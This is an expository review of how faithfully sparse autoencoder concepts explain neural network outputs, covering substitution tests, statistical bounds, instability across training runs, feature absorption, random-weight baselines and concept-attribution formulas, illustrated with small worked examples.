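# Faithfulness of sparse autoencoder concepts: measuring their effect on a model's logits and showing their evidence in the input

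## Sparse autoencoders, logits and what "faithful" means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a short list of recurring patterns, called concepts. Researchers use SAEs to support statements about how a network reached its output, such as "a wheel concept raised the score for *school bus*, and these pixels made the concept active". The first half of that statement is a claim about the output, and the second half is a claim about the input. Either claim can be false even when the concept looks sensible. Papers in this area use "faithful" for both claims and for a couple of others, so readers have to check which one a paper tested.

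### Layers, activations and logits

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers it produces for a particular input are its activations. Most image classifiers have a separate list of activations, called an activation vector, for each region of the picture, and language models have one for each token (a word or piece of a word).

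The final layer produces one raw score for each possible answer: each class in a classifier, each candidate next token in a language model. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p_c = exp(y_c) / Σ_j exp(y_j)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 4 and 2 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 104 and 102.

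Explanations often use the logit rather than the probability because a confident model's probabilities hardly change. When Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, blurred one small patch in photographs of aircraft, the logit of the correct class fell by 0.478 on average and its probability by only 0.020. However, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that the scale of logits varies from one model to another. A drop of 0.5 therefore means little without something to compare it with.

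### Encoding and decoding one vector

An SAE works on the activation vectors of a single layer. Its encoder turns a vector x into a code u, which has one number for each concept, the concept activation. Nearly all of these numbers are zero. Its decoder then multiplies each concept's activation by that concept's learned direction and adds up the results to get x̂, the reconstruction:

u = ReLU(Wx + b)

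x̂ = uV = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_K v_K

The rows v₁ to v_K form the dictionary V, W and b are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Some versions also subtract an average vector before encoding and add it back afterwards. The dictionary has many more entries than x has numbers. Sharma's has 8,192 concepts for vectors of length 768. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 32,000 for vectors of the same length from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. It allows about eight concepts to be active at each position.

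Training adjusts W, b and V to make the reconstruction close to the original while keeping the code sparse. The usual loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖u‖₁, where the second term penalises the total size of the code and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, the network could reproduce its input without separating anything into meaningful parts. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active concepts directly and avoids the penalty's side effect of shrinking every positive activation towards zero.

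A toy example shows the difference. Suppose x = (2, 1, 3), the dictionary has five concepts, and the encoder weights equal the dictionary directions, so Wx measures how well x matches each direction.

| Concept | Direction | Match with x | ReLU, b = 0 | ReLU, b = −1 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
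| 4 | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain ReLU leaves four of the five concepts active, which is not very sparse. An offset of −1 switches off concepts 3 and 4 but also lowers the two remaining activations by 1, which shrinks the reconstruction to (1, 1.2, 1.6). TopK keeps those two activations unchanged. Its reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.8, 2.4), and the part it misses, the reconstruction error, is (0, −0.8, 0.6).

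### Why not neurons, or concepts chosen by hand

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron, which is one number in the activation vector, often doesn't correspond to a single concept. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. An SAE is meant to find those directions.

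Other methods had already moved from neurons to directions. In TCAV (Kim and colleagues, 2018), a researcher collects pictures of a chosen concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random pictures. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept, and the slope of the class score along that direction measures the concept's importance. Collecting the pictures took a lot of work, so Ghorbani and colleagues automated that step in ACE, which cuts images of one class into segments and clusters their activations. ICE and CRAFT replaced clustering with a factorisation into additive, non-negative parts. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) then showed that ACE, ICE, CRAFT and SAEs all approximate a table of activations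 by a code times a dictionary, under different constraints. They treated scoring each concept's importance as a separate step.

ACE, ICE and CRAFT build a separate dictionary for each class, which hides what the classes have in common. Concepts built this way also explain the full set of logits poorly, because directions fitted to pictures of rabbits don't describe pictures of buses well. Kumar and Ahuja tried to reconstruct every logit of an object classifier from the concepts and their importance scores, allowing each method five concepts per class. The average error was 3.33 for ICE, 3.19 for CRAFT and 1.04 for an SAE, which uses one dictionary for all classes. The SAE did best of the seven methods, but Kumar and Ahuja still judged its errors too large to call it faithful.

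### From input to concept, and from concept to logit

An explanation by concepts links the input to concepts, and the concepts to the model's logits. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) writes both links as sums. A concept's activation is the sum of contributions from pixels, and a logit is the sum of contributions from concepts. In the paper's worked example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the *school bus* logit. These sums are exact because the team built the network for that purpose. In an ordinary network, researchers mostly have to approximate the links or test them by experiment.

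When only a linear layer follows the SAE, a concept's contribution to a class's logit is its activation times the dot product of its direction with the class's weights. Suppose the toy vector above feeds a class with weights w = (1, 0.5, 0.5), so that its logit is 2 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 4.0. Concept 1 contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and concept 2 contributes 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. The reconstruction error accounts for the remaining −0.1. Fel, Wang and colleagues rank the concepts in DINOv2 with the same formula, using each concept's average activation over many images.

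Sharma's experiment shows how much the two links can differ. The model is a ConvNeXt network that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Concept 1420 in its SAE responds mostly to flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing. Sharma took the 50 test patches where the concept was most active and intervened in two ways. In the first, Sharma blurred the 3 × 3 block of patches around each peak. In the second, Sharma left the photograph unchanged, set the concept to zero at all 49 positions in the network's grid (an ablation) and ran the remaining layers.

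| Intervention | Fall in concept activation | Fall in correct-class logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the peak | 1.461 | 5.846 | 54% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 0.248 | 1.111 | 6% |
| Set concept 1420 to zero everywhere | all of it | 0.012 | 0% |
| Set a random concept to zero everywhere | – | 0.001 | 0% |

The concept passes the input check because its activation depends far more on that region than on a random one, but it nearly fails the logit check. Blurring a region removes the evidence for every concept that uses it, so the fall of 5.846 doesn't measure how much passed through concept 1420, and the ablation suggests that almost none did.

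The other seven concepts Sharma tested behaved similarly. On average over all eight, the blur lowered the logit by 4.5 and the ablation lowered it by 0.098. Sharma takes this to mean that the evidence for an aircraft type is spread over many concepts and positions. If so, removing one concept at a time may understate the combined effect of related concepts. Eight hand-picked concepts from one SAE are too few to support a general rule, but they show that a good result on one link does not guarantee a good result on the other.

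*Into the Rabbit Hull* contains the opposite case. For the rabbit, fox and cat classes, the three most important concepts include one that Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. These concepts are active around the animal but not on it, yet they vanish when the researchers mask the animal out. The concept is strongly linked to the logit, but someone looking at an activation map, which shows where the concept is active, would conclude that the classifier relies on the background, when the concept actually depends on the animal.

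### Four meanings of "faithful"

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition of a faithful explanation, one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on indirect measurements. These may capture different aspects of faithfulness and give different results, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that treats validation as an open problem. Kumar and Ahuja list eight measures from seven earlier concept methods. Four delete pixels, one deletes model weights, one deletes concepts and two delete nothing. None of the original papers compared its measure with the others. When researchers call an SAE concept "faithful", they are usually making one of four claims.

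One meaning of "faithful" is that the reconstruction preserves the model's output. Gao and colleagues test this by replacing x with x̂, running the rest of the model and measuring how much its predictions change. This tests the dictionary as a whole and doesn't show whether any single concept is right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared reconstruction with feature recovery by training four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two set-ups, all four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, a TopK model, recovered 43%.

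Another claim is that the contributions add up, a property called completeness. In the toy case, 2 and 2.1 add up to 4.1, the logit of the reconstruction, and adding the error term gives the original logit, 4.0. Completeness rules out explanations that leave part of the score unaccounted for, but it doesn't determine how the score is divided, since contributions of 4.1 and 0 would have the same sum.

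"Faithful" can also mean that removing a concept has the effect that its score predicts. In the toy case, setting concept 2 to zero lowers the logit by 2.1, as predicted, because the readout is linear. Later layers can make the effect differ from the score. If a layer passes on only the larger of two concept activations and both equal 3, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the layer's output by 3.

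*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the effect of removing groups of concepts. Predictions from ten concepts that the dictionary shares across models agreed with predictions from the full dictionary in 62–88% of cases. With those ten removed, agreement fell to 26–48%. The test measures agreement with the full dictionary, so it ranks concepts within that dictionary and cannot detect anything the dictionary has missed.

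The last claim is that the evidence shown in the input caused the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a concept they label "Despair" in CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures. In one photograph, the concept is most active on a patch of bare floor. When they traced the activation back through the network, they found that the pixels responsible showed spilled pills, and that the concept became active only when such pills appeared together with a frowning face. Transformers mix information between positions at every layer, so a concept can be active in one place because of evidence in another.

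### Whether people can understand the concept

Interpretability, meaning whether a person can tell what a concept stands for, is separate from all four claims. Researchers measure it by asking people. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had 38 volunteers rate concepts on a five-point scale, and found that showing the pixels responsible for a concept raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and the worst outcome may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model.

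When a dictionary has many thousands of concepts, automated ratings replace human ones. A language model writes a description of each concept, and a score measures how well the description matches the inputs where the concept is active. High scores are easy to get. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), SAEs trained on language models with random weights scored surprisingly close to those from fully trained models.

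Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact but restricted the SAE's training, holding its directions or its encoder at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour they scored 0.73, against 0.72, so some tests that intervene on concepts are also easier to pass than they look. These results don't prove that the concepts are false, since even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input, and an SAE may describe that structure accurately. But a readable concept is weak evidence that the model has learned anything corresponding to it.

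Conversely, it is easy to construct an explanation that is faithful to the logits but uninformative to a person. To check their own measure, Kumar and Ahuja treated each class's final-layer weight vector as that class's only concept. The resulting explanation reproduces every logit exactly, but it shows a person only the classifier's weights.

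## How well the dictionary stands in for the layer it describes

A contribution score describes the SAE's reconstruction x̂, which only approximates the activation x that the model uses. The score can mislead if the reconstruction loses information that later layers need, or if the dictionary divides the activation into parts that play no role of their own in the model. Researchers can measure the lost information directly, but judging the division is harder because nobody has the correct list of parts for a real model.

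### The substitution test

To measure what the reconstruction loses, researchers replace x with x̂ at every position and compare the model's outputs before and after. They often compare the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token. Another measure is the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which compares the full set of probabilities before the substitution (p) with the set after it (q). Simpler options are to compare accuracy on a task or count how often both versions rank the same token first.

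These measures can disagree. Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the first token is correct, and the substitution swaps the other two probabilities. The loss stays at 1 bit, but the KL divergence is 0.6 bits.

The scale also matters. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) divides the increase in loss by the original loss. Another common score compares the increase with the damage from ablating the whole layer:

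loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_substituted) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Ablating a layer usually raises the loss a lot, so the fraction of loss recovered tends to be high. If the loss is 3 for the original model, 12 with the layer ablated and 3.6 with the SAE's reconstruction, the SAE recovers 93% of the loss, yet the loss is still 20% higher than the original. Shu and colleagues cite a more informative comparison from Gao and colleagues, who found that substituting reconstructions can hurt a model as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10%.

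Many papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. This score doesn't use the model's output. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, describes how the score can improve with scale while the model's behaviour gets worse. If the variance of the activations grows faster than the error, the ratio falls and the score rises, even though the error has grown.

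### Why a small error can change the output

SAE training penalises the size of the error and ignores its direction, but later layers respond to some directions much more than to others. In the earlier toy example, x = (2, 1, 3) and x̂ = (2, 1.8, 2.4). The squared error is 1, only 7% of the squared length of x, and replacing x with x̂ barely moves the class's logit, from 4.0 to 4.1. If the model also has a second class with weights (1, −4, 3), the same replacement lowers that class's logit from 7 to 2, and the model's answer changes from the second class to the first.

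In 2024, researchers debated whether SAE errors are unusually harmful in this way. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated a test by Gurnee on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The test compares x̂ with random points at the same distance from x. Substituting x̂ changed the next-token probabilities significantly more than substituting a random point did, which suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model depends on. But the model may hardly use a completely random direction, which makes it a weak comparison. When the researchers chose directions that better resembled real activations, the KL divergence was generally closer to the SAE's. The two were nearly equal at layer 6, though results varied between layers.

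*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that SAE reconstructions behaved fairly similarly to real activations. It moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. On average, this was step 41.1 when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was an SAE reconstruction and 52.5 when it was random.

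According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a linear function of the activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same text as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary doesn't simply remove it. An explanation that lists only concepts leaves out whatever this error contributes, so circuit-tracing methods often keep it as a separate term.

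### A certificate for the whole reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the substitution test into a statistical guarantee. They ask whether measurements made through the SAE can put a useful upper limit on the original model's loss on new text. They count a limit as useful, or "non-vacuous", if it is below log₂ V bits, the loss from giving every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability.

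The method needs a loss with a maximum, so they average the model's probabilities with uniform ones. All losses then fall within an interval of width Δ, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. Next, they run 2.24 million tokens of calibration text through the SAE, keep the 64 strongest concepts at each position, and collect every concept that appears into a pool. On separate text, they measure three quantities:

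- **Proxy loss (R̂):** the loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only concepts from the pool.
- **Loss gap (ε̂):** the average absolute difference between the original model's loss and its loss with the unrestricted reconstruction.
- **Mismatch rate (η̂):** the share of inputs that need a concept outside the pool.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the original model's expected loss R(M) then satisfies

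R(M) ≤ R̂ + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

where N is the number of test sequences. The reasoning is short. The original loss can exceed the loss with the unrestricted reconstruction by at most the loss gap. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing unless an input needs a missing concept, and then it changes the loss by at most Δ. The two square-root terms allow for measuring all this on a finite sample. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the measured terms are 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 = 7.17 bits (rounded), and with 10,000 sequences and δ = 0.05 the sampling terms add 0.75. The bound is 7.92 bits, well below the uniform loss of 16.97.

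Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also compute a stricter bound, which allows for every possible pool of the same size. The table shows both bounds at the first sample size where the stricter one became useful. All losses are in bits.

| Model and layer | Sequences | Original loss | Proxy loss | Bound | Stricter bound | Uniform loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
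| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

Measuring the loss of Llama-3-8B directly, without an SAE, gives a tighter bound of 5.59 bits from the same number of sequences. The certificate is therefore useful only as a test of the SAE, and the uniform loss is a weak baseline for that test.

The layer made a large difference in Llama-3-8B:

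| Layer | Loss gap (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Same top token | Bound with unlimited data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 6.84 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

No amount of test data would make the bound useful at layer 16 or the earlier layers tested. Even at layer 30, which passes easily, the substitution changes the model's top token a third of the time. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, fell from 63.4% to 27.3% with the layer-4 SAE and to 58.2% with the layer-30 SAE.

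To explain the layer effect, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and substituted activations after each subsequent block. Errors were larger at early layers, and the following blocks amplified them severely. At late layers, they were smaller and hardly grew. In GPT-2 Small, the main bound varied little between layers, so the layer effect isn't a general rule.

The Llama SAE was designed to use 192 concepts at a time, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64 so that all three models had the same limit. At layer 30, the stricter bound became useful after about 1,000 sequences with 128 concepts, but only after about 774,000 with 16. Some of the failure at early layers may therefore come from the limit rather than from the dictionary.

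Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make clear that the certificate doesn't apply to single concepts. It depends on the reconstruction and the pool, and many different sets of concepts can add up to the same reconstruction. To check that the pairing of activations with directions matters, they kept all the activation values but assigned them to the wrong concepts, and the loss gap rose sharply in all three models. But they note that the same could happen with a learned dictionary that has no interpretable concepts.

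### Different training runs find different concepts

If an SAE finds the model's own concepts, training it again should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the concepts of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They counted a concept as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

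By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 concepts each for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their concepts. SAEs with about 131,000 concepts each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's concepts appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries and a greater number of active concepts reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

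Many of the unmatched concepts were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

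An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, the number that sets the random starting point. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU encoders, which agree more between runs than TopK encoders do. Runs can also perform similarly without learning similar concepts, a distinction that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes in its subtitle.

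In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 concepts, and counted how often each concept reappeared in the other runs. About 52% were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of them, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable concepts, but at similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

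Removing stable concepts also damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing concepts from the reconstruction and running the rest of the network. The difference held even though they removed four unstable concepts for every stable one, because unstable concepts are active less often. The unstable concepts often responded to surface details, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable concepts.

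Taken together, though, unstable concepts occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. This could happen if, for example, a model stored 20 features in a two-dimensional plane. Many different sets of directions can describe that plane equally well, and each run may settle on a different set. When Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data of this kind, SAEs recovered the plane but not the features in it. The directions of those features reappeared only about 25% of the time, while features outside the plane almost always reappeared. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable concept in a real model.

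Networks with random weights can score well on automated interpretability, but checking whether concepts reappear can help distinguish them from trained networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable concepts fell sharply.

### Concepts that stay off when they should be on

A concept can also reappear in every run and still fail to activate on some inputs where it belongs. In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified, a specific concept activates in place of a general one. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a concept for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" when the dictionary also has a concept for that token.

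Sparsity encourages this. Suppose "starts with L" has direction (1, 0), "lion" has direction (0, 1), and the model represents the word "lion" as (1, 1). An SAE with these two directions needs two active concepts to reconstruct it. If the SAE changes its "lion" direction to (0.71, 0.71), it needs only one, with an activation of 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the code is sparser, but any contribution that the first letter makes to a logit is now attributed to "lion", and none to "starts with L". *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports that Chanin and colleagues found that changing the dictionary size or the level of sparsity does not solve the problem.

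Bal's own experiments show another way for a concept to stay off. Bal trained a tiny network to store 32 known features in 8 numbers, and it kept 22 and dropped 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 concepts on those 8 numbers and applied a common test, which counts a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some SAE direction is at least 0.9.

In the better SAE, which allowed four active concepts, all 22 features passed. Two of them had nearly perfect matches, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, but neither matching concept was ever active in 500 inputs that contained its feature, so ablating it had no effect. In a weaker SAE with 13 active concepts, 18 features passed, and the matching concept was never active for three of them.

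This happened because the network had stored some features in pairs with opposite directions. The SAE learned one direction for each pair, and since concept activations cannot be negative, the concept responds to only one of the two features. A test that kept the sign would have rejected these matches, so the problem lies partly in how researchers compare directions. The direction still worked for edits. When Bal forced the concept to a negative value, the network's output for the missing feature rose as intended. Ablating and steering the same concept can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about it.

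Bal's abstract also gives a much higher failure rate of 77%, from an earlier run of the weaker SAE. It covers all 22 best matches, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 failures as passing the 0.9 threshold. There is little evidence from real models so far. In a published SAE for GPT-2, only 7 of 83 hand-written concepts had a match, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven was never active.

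### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

Real models, unlike tiny networks, don't have known features, so Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose a task that researchers already understood well. GPT-2 Small is given sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model relies on three facts: which name appears once, which appears twice, and which comes first.

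Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary directly from these facts. The direction for "Mary is the recipient" is the average activation over all sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. They reconstructed each activation by adding the three relevant directions to the overall average, then compared these reconstructions with those from SAEs.

The first test substituted the SAE's reconstruction for the original activation and measured how far the model still preferred the correct name to the other one. The reverse test removed the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation plus the SAE's error. If the error still contains useful information, the model will do better than with the average alone. Basic ReLU SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on both tests. SAEs trained on general web text did not, so a dictionary that works well on average can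 fail on a particular task.

The researchers next tested whether they could edit one fact while leaving the others alone. For example, they changed the recipient from John to Mary by removing one concept and adding another. They counted the edit as successful if the model made the same prediction as when they inserted the activation from a real sentence about Mary. They also measured how much of the reconstruction the edit removed, because an SAE with a separate concept for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by replacing the whole activation.

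The basic SAEs were much worse at this than the supervised dictionary, but TopK SAEs trained on the task nearly matched it, especially when the researchers could pick the concepts that worked best for each edit. This is some of the better evidence that SAE concepts can correspond to variables a model uses. But it covers one task with very uniform sentences, and the strongest results come from SAEs trained on those sentences.

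### SAEs with random parts

Makelov and colleagues also tried an SAE whose dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values, and it did significantly worse at editing. Korznikov and colleagues made this kind of comparison the centre of their study, and their results were less favourable to trained SAEs. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay random, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
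- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide what each concept responds to stay random, and the SAE learns the activation thresholds and the dictionary directions.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, most of one SAE's directions had barely moved, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

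The table shows results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active concepts. The probing test measures how well the best one or five concepts predict a property of the text, such as its sentiment or programming language. The editing test transfers concept activations from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language people speak in Paris.

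| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one concept | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five concepts | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The best of these baselines came close to the fully trained SAE on automated interpretability. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of concepts scored above 0.7. The substitution test didn't clearly separate the baselines from fully trained SAEs either. Soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs on both loss and KL divergence, and sometimes did better.

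Korznikov and colleagues overstate this result when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures report the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline does well on all of them. The gaps between trained SAEs and the baselines are often small, but most are statistically significant. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-concept probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

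The soft-frozen baseline is also not purely random, because its directions have plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting value, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691, but the editing score fell only to 0.681. This supports their broader point that the editing test depends little on learned directions.

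At the other two layers, the editing test provided little basis for comparing the SAEs. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at these layers, and one baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485.

Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that SAEs may represent things through groups of concepts rather than single ones. They reply that the baselines stay competitive when the probe can use five concepts. However, the trained SAEs' lead was larger with five concepts than with one in five of the six comparisons, which gives the objection some support.

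The two studies with frozen dictionaries may also contradict each other less than they seem to. Makelov and colleagues allowed an edit to change only two concepts, while Korznikov and colleagues' test learns which of many concepts to transfer. With enough random directions to choose from, it is easier to assemble an edit that works. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and recommend reporting the same baselines alongside every new SAE.

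### When another dictionary divides the same activation

The toy example shows how the choice of dictionary affects a contribution score. The first SAE reconstructed the activation as x̂ = (2, 1.8, 2.4) using the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Suppose a second SAE also has (0, 0.6, 0.8), but has (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) instead of (1, 0, 0). It can produce exactly the same reconstruction:

2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.8, 2.4)

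2.5 × (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) + 1.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.8, 2.4)

For the class with weights (1, 0.5, 0.5), the contributions are:

| Concept | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | – |
| (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | – | 3.05 |
| (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| Total | 4.10 | 4.10 |

The substitution test cannot distinguish these SAEs because their reconstructions are identical. In both, the contributions add up to the reconstruction's logit, and ablating a concept lowers the logit by exactly its score. Yet the contribution of (0, 0.6, 0.8) is twice as large in the first SAE as in the second. Comparing directions would show a perfect match for this concept, but its activation also depends on which other concepts can help reconstruct the same vector. Makelov and colleagues describe the extreme case, an SAE with one concept for each combination of facts. The matching concept would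 receive the whole contribution, and the separate facts would receive none.

A statement such as "this concept added 2.1 to the logit" is therefore true only for a particular dictionary. To make a claim about the model itself, researchers need to check that the score stays roughly the same when they retrain the SAE. If it doesn't, the combined contribution of a group of related concepts may be more reliable. In this example, the total is 4.1 for both SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable concepts occupy a reproducible region, which gives some support to this approach, although they measured the effect of concepts on overall loss rather than on particular logits.

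## Computing how much a concept contributes to a logit

There are several ways to compute a concept's contribution to a logit, even with a fixed dictionary. Most of these methods agree when the rest of the model is linear. In a nonlinear model, a concept's effect depends on which other concepts are active, so the methods measure different things and can give very different numbers for the same concept.

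### When only a linear layer follows

If the SAE sits just before a classifier's final linear layer, the logit of class c is

y_c = Σ_i u_i (v_i · w_c) + e · w_c + bias

where w_c holds the class's weights and e is the reconstruction error. As before, concept i contributes u_i (v_i · w_c).

In their 2023 paper on concept extraction and importance, Fel and colleagues derived formulas for several standard importance methods in this setting, leaving out the reconstruction error. The table applies these formulas to the toy example with w = (1, 0.5, 0.5) and absent concepts set to zero. It also includes Shapley values and Sobol indices, which follow from the same algebra and are defined below.

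| Method | Formula | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | v · w | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × activation, integrated gradients, ablation, Shapley value | u (v · w) | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| RISE (average logit under random scaling, with this concept kept whole) | ½ (y + u (v · w)) | 3.05 | 3.10 |
| Sobol index | squared contribution ÷ sum of squares | 0.48 | 0.52 |

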